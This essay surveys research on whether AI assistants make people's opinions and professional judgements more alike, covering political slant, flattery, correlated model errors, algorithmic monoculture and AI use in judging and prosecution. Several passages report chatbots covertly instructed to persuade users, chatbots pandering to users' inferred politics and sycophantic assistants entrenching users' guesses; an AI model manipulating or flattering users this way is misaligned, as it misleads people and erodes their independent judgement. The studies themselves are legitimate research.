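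An ordinary assistant might not push opinions in one direction. When Jakesch and colleagues first tested their tool, it began to follow the writer's opinion whenever the writer argued strongly against the tool's assigned view. They had to add a second hidden instruction to keep it arguing for that view. Without that instruction, the tool would have been closer to the case in the table where the assistant agrees with the user and the variance does not change.

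### The leanings of ordinary assistants

Most commercial models seem to lean towards the political middle. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test before Sweden's election in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed markedly on migration, crime and gender.

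A model can also get a moderate overall score by giving left-leaning answers on some issues and right-leaning answers on others. It would then pull its users' opinions left or right depending on the issue.

Besides leaning left or right, chatbots can favour the status quo. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports on research by Wynes, Shah and Milardović, who gave six chatbots policy dilemmas in two versions. For example, one version was about whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce emissions savings somewhat, and the other was about whether to repeal an existing rule that makes them pause. Across all the dilemmas, the chatbots recommended adopting about 34% of new policies but keeping about 70% of existing ones. Only 6.2% of the variation in answers came from differences between chatbots, so switching to another would rarely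 avoid this bias.

If users took this advice, people living under the same law would tend to converge on keeping it, while people in countries with opposite laws could move further apart even though they used the same model.

Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* found that the most widely used chatbots all steer conversations away from extreme positions. On average, Grok steers them towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. This is close to the model's condition for convergence, but it doesn't show how far users' opinions move.

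Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, measured the effect of ordinary AI answers on readers' opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, written by either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), opinions on related issues averaged 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries and 3.47 after Wikipedia's. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations overall, and was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately.

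The experiment compares two shared texts, one read by each group. Switching from Wikipedia to ChatGPT could therefore shift public opinion slightly without making it less varied.

The researchers also told GPT-4o to write some summaries with a liberal or a conservative slant. After reading the liberal version, conservatives moved by 0.190 points, moderates by 0.177 and liberals by 0.205. This looks more like a uniform shift than convergence. Under the simple model, conservatives should have moved furthest, because they started furthest from the liberal version. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, so it probably widened the gap between them and liberals. These differences between groups are imprecise, but they give some reason to doubt that everyone moves by the same fraction of the distance.

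### How often assistants change opinions, and for how long

Experiments usually make people discuss a chosen issue, which users at home may never raise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Over the next eight weeks, those users' views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A single open debate with a chatbot at the end of the study moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations.

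The hidden persuasion had few chances to work. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the third of users whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet their opinions shifted no more. If small shifts kept adding up, the effect should also have grown over time, but weekly surveys showed no clear growth.

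The chatbot argued against each user's own view, so this experiment resembles the first row of the table. Supporters and opponents moved towards each other, and the figures for each group imply that the gap between them narrowed by about 0.08 standard deviations after the hidden persuasion and 0.64 after the open debate. An assistant that always disagrees with its user can bring opinions together, but few people would choose to use one every day.

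Some of the effect of a more direct conversation can last for weeks. Earlier in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to give some of them a positive view of it. Those users became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations compared with users who had a balanced discussion, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. If most influence fades like this, people's opinions will converge only when they consult assistants on the same subject often enough to renew the effect before it fades.

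Political conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in the last week of September 2026, according to figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But many people may each have a few such conversations. Surveys put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on the question, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

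### Personalisation and flattery

CITP Blog, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also describes a test of whether ChatGPT gives different political information to different people. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts, both with and without its memory of earlier conversations. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer but were not shown whether memory was on.

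In a preliminary result, turning memory on moved the answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale, personalised answers differed from unpersonalised ones by only about 0.1 points more than two unpersonalised answers differed from each other. Democrats and Republicans still received broadly similar answers, so memory alone would do little to stop their opinions from converging.

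Longer conversations may push users further apart. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who never stated their political views, though the chatbots could infer them. In 60–90% of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint. They also recommended different news sources to users with different politics. The effect was strongest for simulated users with the most extreme views. Burn-Murdoch, by contrast, found that chatbots steered such people towards the centre, even when the chatbots knew their politics.

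Both findings can be true if a chatbot moves towards a hardliner but stops short of the hardliner's position. In that case, shown in the halfway row of the table, opinions still converge, but about half as much as they would if everyone received the same answer. The studies also used different conversations, and neither measured real users' opinions afterwards, so it is unclear which better reflects everyday use.

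Flattery could make people more confident in an opinion without changing it. In one experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with the help of an ordinary GPT model. Their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The paper argues that a flattering assistant tends to supply examples that fit the user's guess, so the user doesn't see examples that would disprove it. The experiment didn't test political opinions, but if flattery has the same effect on them, it would keep people's views apart by making those views harder to change.

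Personalisation may make an assistant only slightly more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring political arguments to a person's background or initial attitude had only a small effect. In the paper's own five-day trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. Repeated use explained more of the change in how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it than personalisation did.

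In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people shifted their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that opposed their views than after talking to either of two other types. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations that defied what people expected of each party, such as ones with a chatbot on the user's own side that disagreed with them. These conversations reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans. This doesn't show that their opinions converged, since people can dislike their opponents less while disagreeing with them just as much.

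### The same balanced answer for everyone

A balanced assistant would not push the average towards one side, but in the simple model everyone still moves towards the same point. Whether this happens in practice depends on the kind of balance. An answer that offers only a compromise gives users one position to adopt, and neutral essays were more common among heavy AI users in the experiment on money and happiness. An answer that sets out the case for each side leaves users free to reach different conclusions. A lawyer who sees all four readings of the lease might choose any of them, including one they would not have thought of alone.

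Even so, if the assistant gives every lawyer the same three arguments for each reading, they may still disagree about the conclusion but no longer consider the arguments it leaves out. A survey of their conclusions alone would not detect this.

In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral AI model influenced like-minded groups more than mixed ones, possibly because it introduced a perspective that the like-minded groups lacked. Giving two opposed groups the same neutral answer might therefore add variety within each group while making the groups more like each other.

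Developers' published policies put a lot of weight on individual users' freedom. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should speak frankly and treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, says that AI should let people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. OpenAI has also quoted a line from the Spec that tells models to generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum.

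These commitments are most useful to people who already know what they think. Someone who wants help arguing for stronger tenants' rights can get it, and so can their opponent. Someone who asks an open question lets the assistant choose where to start, and a frank answer may influence them more than a guarded one would. If a million people ask such questions, the assistant can respect each person's freedom and still give them all the same starting point.

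According to Science News, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI so that the initial idea is his. A developer could similarly have the assistant ask for the user's view first, but the assistant might then simply agree with it.

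## What shared errors do to group judgement

People who disagree about how strongly the law should protect tenants may all have good reasons. But when two lawyers give different estimates of the damages a court will award, at least one of them is wrong. If an AI assistant makes such estimates more alike, that might be an improvement.

### Disagreement as noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the case against this kind of variety in their book *Noise* (2021). By noise they mean unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. A client usually gets whichever lawyer is free, and the advice should not depend on who that happens to be. Their argument uses a standard equation:

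average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the judges' average error, and noise is the spread of their judgements around their own average. Suppose one lawyer estimates damages of £40,000, another estimates £70,000, and the court awards £50,000. In thousands of pounds, the errors are −10 and +20, so the bias is 5 and the noise is 15. The average squared error is 250, of which 25 comes from bias and 225 from noise. An assistant that led both lawyers to say £55,000 would remove the noise, and with it 90% of the squared error, using no more information about the case than the two lawyers had between them.

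The second argument is that fairness requires treating like cases alike. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when they affect different people. If one client settles for too little, it doesn't help them that another client's lawyer was overconfident.

### Disagreement as a resource

The firm could also get to £55,000 without AI, by asking both lawyers and averaging their answers. Scott Page, who studies collective intelligence at the University of Michigan, describes the benefit with an identity that he calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

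(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

Here θ is the true value, sᵢ is one person's estimate, and c is the average of all n estimates. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. For the two lawyers, this gives 25 = 250 − 225.

These are the same three numbers as before, because Page's identity is the noise equation rearranged. Page uses "diversity" for what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call "noise". This variation adds to the error if one lawyer decides each case. If the firm averages everyone's estimates, it removes the variation and leaves only the bias.

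Under this identity, a group can become more diverse without becoming more accurate. If the first lawyer had said £20,000 instead of £40,000, diversity would have risen from 225 to 625, but the group's squared error would still be 25, because the average individual squared error would have risen by the same amount. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises arguments for diversity that overlook the different roles of ability and diversity. Averaging helps to the extent that people err in different directions.

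### How correlation limits a group

Suppose that n people judge a case without any overall bias. Each has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one person's error gives no clue to another's, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of the group's average comes from adding n individual variances of σ² to n(n − 1) shared terms of ρσ², then dividing by n²:

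variance of the average = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The group's typical error is the square root of this. As the group grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the second approaches ρ, so adding more people cannot bring the typical error below σ√ρ. The table applies the formula to 25 people.

| | Typical error of one person (σ) | Correlation (ρ) | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
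| Without AI | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Without AI | 10 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Without AI | 10 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Without AI | 10 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| With AI | 6 | 0.9 | 5.7 |

In the last row, an assistant has cut each person's error from 10 to 6 but raised the correlation to 0.9. This helps anyone who decides alone, but the error of a 25-person panel that used to be independent has risen from 2.0 to 5.7, which is only slightly lower than one person's error.

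Members of real panels seldom err independently, since colleagues share training and information. If the errors of the panel in the example already had a correlation of about 0.3, the panel would do equally well with or without AI. If the correlation was higher, it would do better with AI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites 0.1–0.3 as the usual range for human crowds, which would mean that most panels do worse with AI, though some only slightly.

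The 6 and the 0.9 are illustrative, and AI need not affect both numbers this way. There is good evidence that it can reduce individual error. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in a given month. Those who could consult GPT-4 Turbo had 24–28% less error than those with a weaker assistant that gave no forecasts. The evidence that AI raises the correlation between people's errors is less consistent. He, Li and colleagues found in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) that AI help during diagnosis made medical trainees more accurate and their remaining errors less alike.

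### How often models make the same mistakes

If colleagues use different models, the correlation between their errors depends partly on whether the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

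On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models that agreed on the right answer appear to share an error.

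Correlations between pairs of models also do not show how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no voting scheme could have selected the right answer to those. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

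According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works if each voter does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Models often fail the second condition. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, and Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent votes:

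n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The formula for the variance of an average can be used to work out the size of an independent group that would be as reliable as the correlated one. By this calculation, the 25 people in the last row of the table are as reliable as about 1.1 independent people. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in 11. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a 15-model vote scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, while the best model alone scored 90.5%.

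Using different models still helps somewhat. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates on four sets of questions. The correlation between errors was 0.73–0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.37–0.60 for answers from different models. If each of the 25 people used a different model and this lowered the correlation from 0.9 to 0.6, the group's error would fall from 5.7 to 4.7, which is still more than twice the error of an independent panel.

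Spiro found a higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Part of this probably comes from the questions, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The 0.1–0.3 range for human crowds comes from earlier research, so it may not be comparable.

Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced people on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But they were also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro accounted for this, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and the site's users had little reason to copy the models because they were better forecasters.

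### One ranking for every employer

Shared errors can do harm in a hiring market even though nobody averages the employers' judgements. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

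In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is slightly more accurate and gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second must take the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had ranked the candidates independently, its first choice might still be available. Under the conditions Kleinberg and Raghavan set out, the first choice of one ranking is better on average than the second choice of another ranking of equal accuracy. A shared algorithm therefore has to be somewhat more accurate than independent rankings to make up for the lost independence.

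A small example using one of the ranking models in their paper shows why the firms might adopt the algorithm anyway. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The algorithm ranks the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for each firm's own ranking. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| The firm uses | Its rival uses its own ranking | Its rival uses the algorithm |
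|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both adopt it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.242 each would get if neither did. Once both firms use the algorithm, it no longer gives either an advantage over the other, but they still lose the independence of their judgements. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

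The loss is only about 0.5% in this example and about 4% in one of theirs. If the algorithm's ranking put the best candidate first 65% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing makes no difference or even helps. Later work also suggests that the damage is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that outcomes can improve greatly when firms take account of their rivals' use of the algorithm instead of simply following its recommendations.

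### The same person refused everywhere

Average quality is a poor guide to who bears the errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. It measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three would be expected to wrongly refuse one applicant in 1,000. If all three actually wrongly refuse one in 100, the measure is 10.

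In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same sample of people generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. The two sets of models were almost equally accurate, so testing each model alone would not have revealed the difference. The measure of shared failures stayed close to 1 for racial groups, so a check for discrimination between groups could also miss these individuals. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In the image experiments, models built on a shared pre-trained model produced less homogeneous outcomes than models trained from scratch.

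Kim and colleagues simulated the effect in hiring, using 20 language models to rate real CVs. Each of 20 firms chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected many of them too.

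Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is largely mistaken. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Once one firm has hired its first choice, the next can hire the runner-up. Sharing an algorithm changes who misses out, and it is unclear whether the result is less fair. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a market with a fixed number of jobs, hired applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because they had more offers to choose from.

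This reply is convincing for jobs if the number of vacancies stays the same. It is weaker for loans, because a lender can refuse everyone below a certain score without lending the money to someone else. If all lenders share a model that underrates a creditworthy borrower, that borrower may get no loan, and nobody else necessarily gains from the mistake.

### When convergence is convergence on the truth

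The best argument for a shared system is that it may be accurate. Two perfect forecasters would always agree, so less variety can be a sign of better judgement. In the market simulation, firms hired the highest-rated applicants most reliably when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the overlap.

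A shared system only has to be more accurate than the person it helps if that person would otherwise decide alone, but to replace a panel it has to be more accurate than the panel's combined judgement. In the example with 25 people, if the assistant raises the correlation between their errors to 0.9, it must cut each person's error from 10 to about 2.1 to match a fully independent panel. If the panel's errors had a correlation of 0.1 without the assistant, cutting each person's error to 3.9 would be enough.

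A shared system can also pool separate estimates itself. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which firms used separate estimates of each candidate, one shared estimate, or a shared average of all the separate estimates. The shared average led to the best hires, followed closely by the separate estimates, and the single shared estimate did worst. The problem is therefore reusing one error-prone estimate, and sharing can help when what is shared is an average of separate estimates. But producing those estimates costs money, and people who have all consulted the same assistant first cannot supply them.

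Even an accurate system has to keep learning, and Hedden and Raghavan consider this the most serious remaining objection. They simulated people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates, where each person picked whichever had done better so far. When everyone saw the same record, a few early failures could make them all abandon the better option, so nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Groups that kept separate records identified the better option more often.

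All of this assumes a true value, θ in Page's identity. An estimate of what a court will award has one, but an ambiguous lease may have four readings that a competent lawyer could defend. When there is no correct answer, the differences between readings are not errors, and a gain in accuracy cannot make up for losing three of the readings. Averaging them would not help either, since a client can only sublet the flat or not sublet it.

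Test scores can hide this problem. In Kohli's study, a model's answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, even when many of them had chosen another label. Kohli cites research showing that people disagree on such questions systematically, not just through carelessness. If 55 people favour one answer and 45 another, a panel of models that unanimously chooses the first gets full marks, and anyone who sees only the score won't know there was a second answer to consider.

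The fairness argument still applies to such questions, because tenants with identical leases have good reason to want the same answer. Lawyers can reach that consistency by debating the possible readings and settling on one. If they get it from a model's default answer, they may never have compared the readings.

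## Legal interpretation and judicial writing

If the dispute over the lease reaches court, a judge has to choose one reading and explain why. In common-law systems, such as those of England, most of Canada and most of the United States, the explanation matters to people outside the case because later courts follow earlier decisions and find much of the law in the reasons judges gave.

Suppose two judges, in separate cases, each rule that a tenant may sublet. One reasons that the clause forbids only a transfer of the whole lease. The other reasons that the landlord lost the right to object by accepting rent from the subtenant. In a later case where the landlord has accepted no such rent, the tenant would win on the first judge's reasoning but might lose on the second's. A higher court can compare the two reasons and choose between them. If both judges had given the same reason, both tenants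 would still have won, but the higher court would have had only one reason to consider.

Judges hearing the same case can also disagree in writing. A judge who accepts the result but not the reasons can write a concurrence, and one who rejects the result can write a dissent, which a later court may adopt. A study that recorded only which side won would therefore miss much of the variety that the common law depends on.

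### From author to editor

*Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a 2026 column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, argues that AI drafting could narrow the range of reasons judges give. Canadian judges are not allowed to delegate their decisions to AI, but some use it to help write judgments, for example to summarise the facts or the relevant law. The more of this text a judge keeps, the more the judge is editing rather than writing. The columnist fears that judges would then converge on the arguments and wording that the models tend to produce, leaving the law fewer directions in which to develop.

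Even a summary of the facts can have this effect. If the summary of the subletting dispute doesn't mention that the landlord accepted rent, the judge may never think of the second route.

The column's evidence comes from essays. It cites the finding that different companies' models repeatedly produce the same few arguments, and other studies in which human essays collectively had two to eight times as much creative content as GPT-4's. None of this research involved judges, who have to answer the parties' arguments. Opposing lawyers can supply a line of reasoning that the judge's AI assistant missed, unless they have consulted similar assistants. Editors can also restore some variety, as human revisers did in the experiment that passed stories along a chain of contributors.

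The columnist concedes that some uniformity is good. Precedent limits what judges can say, and critics have objected to judgments with pop-culture references or literary flourishes. Jon Khan, a Canadian lawyer, goes further and argues for more standardised judicial reasons, a case the columnist calls compelling. His dissertation, *Deliberate "Design"*, also recommends standardised data gathering and continuing analysis of how the legal system performs.

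The columnist replies that judges should choose where to converge. A court that adopts a standard layout can debate it first and change it later, whereas a model's defaults come from its training data and its developer's choices. If every judgment listed the issues in the same order, lawyers might even find it easier to see where two judges' reasoning differed.

The risk grows as judges rely more on AI. According to Slaw, it is far greater for a judge who edits an AI draft than for one who uses AI only to check grammar, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that even grammar edits can change a text's meaning.

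### Judging what is reasonable

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* provides more direct evidence on legal judgement. The law sometimes sets a rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Often it sets a standard instead, such as requiring a shop to clean up a spill within a reasonable time, and someone has to judge how long that is. The researchers asked for a number in 25 such situations, including a building delay, a landlord's notice before entering a flat and the length of a police traffic stop.

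They surveyed 500 people, asking about half for a reasonable amount and the rest for an ideal one. They then asked 26 models, which six companies had released in 2024 and 2025, the "reasonable" version of every question, repeating each question 20 times per model. They compared the models' answers with those of the people who had answered the same version.

The researchers conclude that the models generally tracked human judgement. The models' and people's answers did not differ significantly in level, spread or overall pattern on construction delays or on how many inappropriate comments a co-worker can make before someone should report them. All three measures differed on 16 of the 25 questions, though most of the differences in level were moderate. Several of the larger differences in level favoured governments or companies.

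| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

The researchers write that none of the models' average answers differed wildly from people's, but this is hard to accept for the last row. They did not design the questions to test for a political lean, so the pattern is only suggestive. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

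The models usually varied less than people did. The researchers measured spread as the median distance between each answer and the middle one, and reported it for 22 questions. The models' spread was smaller on 13, equal on four and larger on five. On the question about landlords' notice, which is not among the 22, almost every model answer was 24 hours. The researchers interpret this as treating a standard like a rule, but the models may have been repeating an actual rule. California's civil code, for instance, presumes that 24 hours is reasonable.

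These results probably overstate the variety that courts would lose. The human participants were members of the public, and judges, who share training and precedents, might give more similar answers. The questions also left out the facts that a judge would use to decide whether a particular tenant needed more notice.

### Consulting a model on ordinary meaning

In a 2024 concurrence, Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, suggested that courts might consult language models about what words ordinarily mean. The case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judges often give such words their everyday meaning, and models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing. According to a passage quoted in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Newsom had first thought the idea "positively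 ludicrous" but had come round to "a pretty firm 'maybe'". In a second concurrence that year, he compared several models' answers on the phrase "physically restrained".

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, make two objections to using models to interpret legal texts. One is that the answers are unreliable, because a small change to the prompt, the settings or the model can reverse them. They compare this to surveying one person with questions made up on the spot. The other is that a consistent answer might still measure the wrong thing. Cereal buyers could give a very consistent estimate of the sun's temperature, but astronomers would learn nothing from it. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also reject the promise that models can supply objective evidence of what a legal text means.

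Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, tested GPT-4 Turbo against real decisions in eight federal appeals cases. The model had to classify a legal text as ambiguous or unambiguous, and its answer differed from the court's half the time. This is no better than chance, but eight cases are too few to estimate the model's accuracy with any confidence. The question matters a great deal for variety in legal interpretation because a court that finds a text unambiguous normally applies it as written. A judge who wrongly accepts a model's answer that a text is unambiguous may therefore never consider other readings.

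The objection about reliability also complicates the worry about homogenisation. If small changes in wording reverse a model's answer, judges who each write their own prompt will not all converge. Some will disagree only because they worded their prompts differently. This is noise in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's sense, and it will not give later courts a considered alternative. A standard prompt would reduce the noise, but it would also lead more judges to the same answer. Agreement between several models does not provide much independent support for an answer either, since models often share errors.

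AI assistants that search the web can also converge on whatever view they find. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, gives the example of a French debate, much of it in academic journals, over which of two high courts could review a budget that the government adopted by ordinance. Someone who publishes the only view that AI tools can retrieve could shape the answers that everyone gets from them on that question.

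### A default towards prosecution

Prosecutors also give written reasons in memos that recommend whether to charge someone. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate more than 140,000 such memos from 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences. They varied the suspect's name and race, whether the request came from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and whether the prompt was short or detailed. They also made a second version of each report with a legal flaw, which ranged from a minor inconsistency to a serious constitutional violation.

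Each memo came with a score for how strongly the case favoured charges, with anything above 50 in favour. The researchers had expected racial bias but found almost no difference by race. They did find a lean towards prosecution under every prompt. The table gives the average scores that their statistical model implies.

| Prompt | Original report | Severe legal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, detailed | 73.9 | 38.6 |
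| Prosecutor, detailed | 80.5 | 48.7 |
| Defence, short | 84.5 | 69.5 |
| Prosecutor, short | 87.9 | 60.2 |

Minor and moderate flaws lowered the scores by only a few points. A severe flaw brought the average below 50, but only with the detailed prompts. One memo predicted charges in a drug case while acknowledging that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

Two features of the design make the model's lean harder to interpret. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score there is a prediction that a defence lawyer might want, not a recommendation. The researchers also did not have prosecutors score the same reports, all of which involved an arrest, so it is unclear how far the model departed from normal practice. The weak response to legal flaws is more worrying, because a flaw should matter whatever the local charging policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo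 is now several generations old, and newer models may respond to flaws differently.

Pulvino and colleagues suggest that the lean comes from training data, since prosecutions produce more documents than dismissals. They did not test this explanation.

### A common slant and a loss of variety

As with opinions, a slant and a loss of variety can each occur without the other, as the reasonableness questions show. On how many loud events a year a football field near a quiet neighbourhood should hold, a model's answer was about as likely to be above a person's as below it, but the models' spread was only two events, compared with five for people. On immigrant detention, a model's answer exceeded a person's about 94% of the time, but the models' answers still varied widely in absolute terms, with a spread of 60 days compared with eight for people.

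A slanted assistant could make a lenient prosecutor's office and a strict one harsher by the same amount, which would leave the gap between them unchanged. If both offices instead followed its recommendations, the gap would disappear, even though local voters may have wanted that difference in policy. The memo study measured the model's slant but not how prosecutors would respond to it.

Different models may have different slants. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* warns that, on the same facts, one chatbot may recommend a charge of attempted murder and another aggravated assault. Using several models could then preserve some variety, but the charge a suspect faced would depend on which model the prosecutor happened to use.

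The two problems also need different remedies. An office that knows its assistant's scores run 20 points too high can subtract 20, but adjusting the scores cannot reveal a defence that none of the memos mentioned.

### Whether judges should use AI to write

The law professor Lawrence Lessig extended his opposition to "AI-shaming" to judges in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (Lessig, 2026), a December post on the rise of AI-written judicial opinions. His general argument, quoted in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026), is that important people constantly have staff write for them and everyone accepts it, so anyone who shames ordinary people for using AI should also shame the powerful for using staff.

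Judges fit that description well, since many have law clerks who draft opinions. The comparison answers the complaint that a judge should write every word alone, but it answers the worry about variety less well, because a thousand judges with different clerks receive drafts from many people, even if the clerks went to similar law schools.

In *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, an October 2026 essay on Verfassungsblog, Mukherjee and Chakrabarty ask what lawyers lose when models do the writing, and how this might change the promise that law school teaches students to "think" like a lawyer. One possible loss is the chance to discover a mistake. For example, a judge who favours a tenant may realise only while drafting that the argument about accepted rent conflicts with an earlier case. A fluent draft from a model can hide that conflict, and Grimmelman and colleagues warn that models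 can produce persuasive legal prose without the work of legal reasoning. Nathalie Smuha writes that good judging requires human virtues as well as knowledge of the law (abstract reproduced in *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

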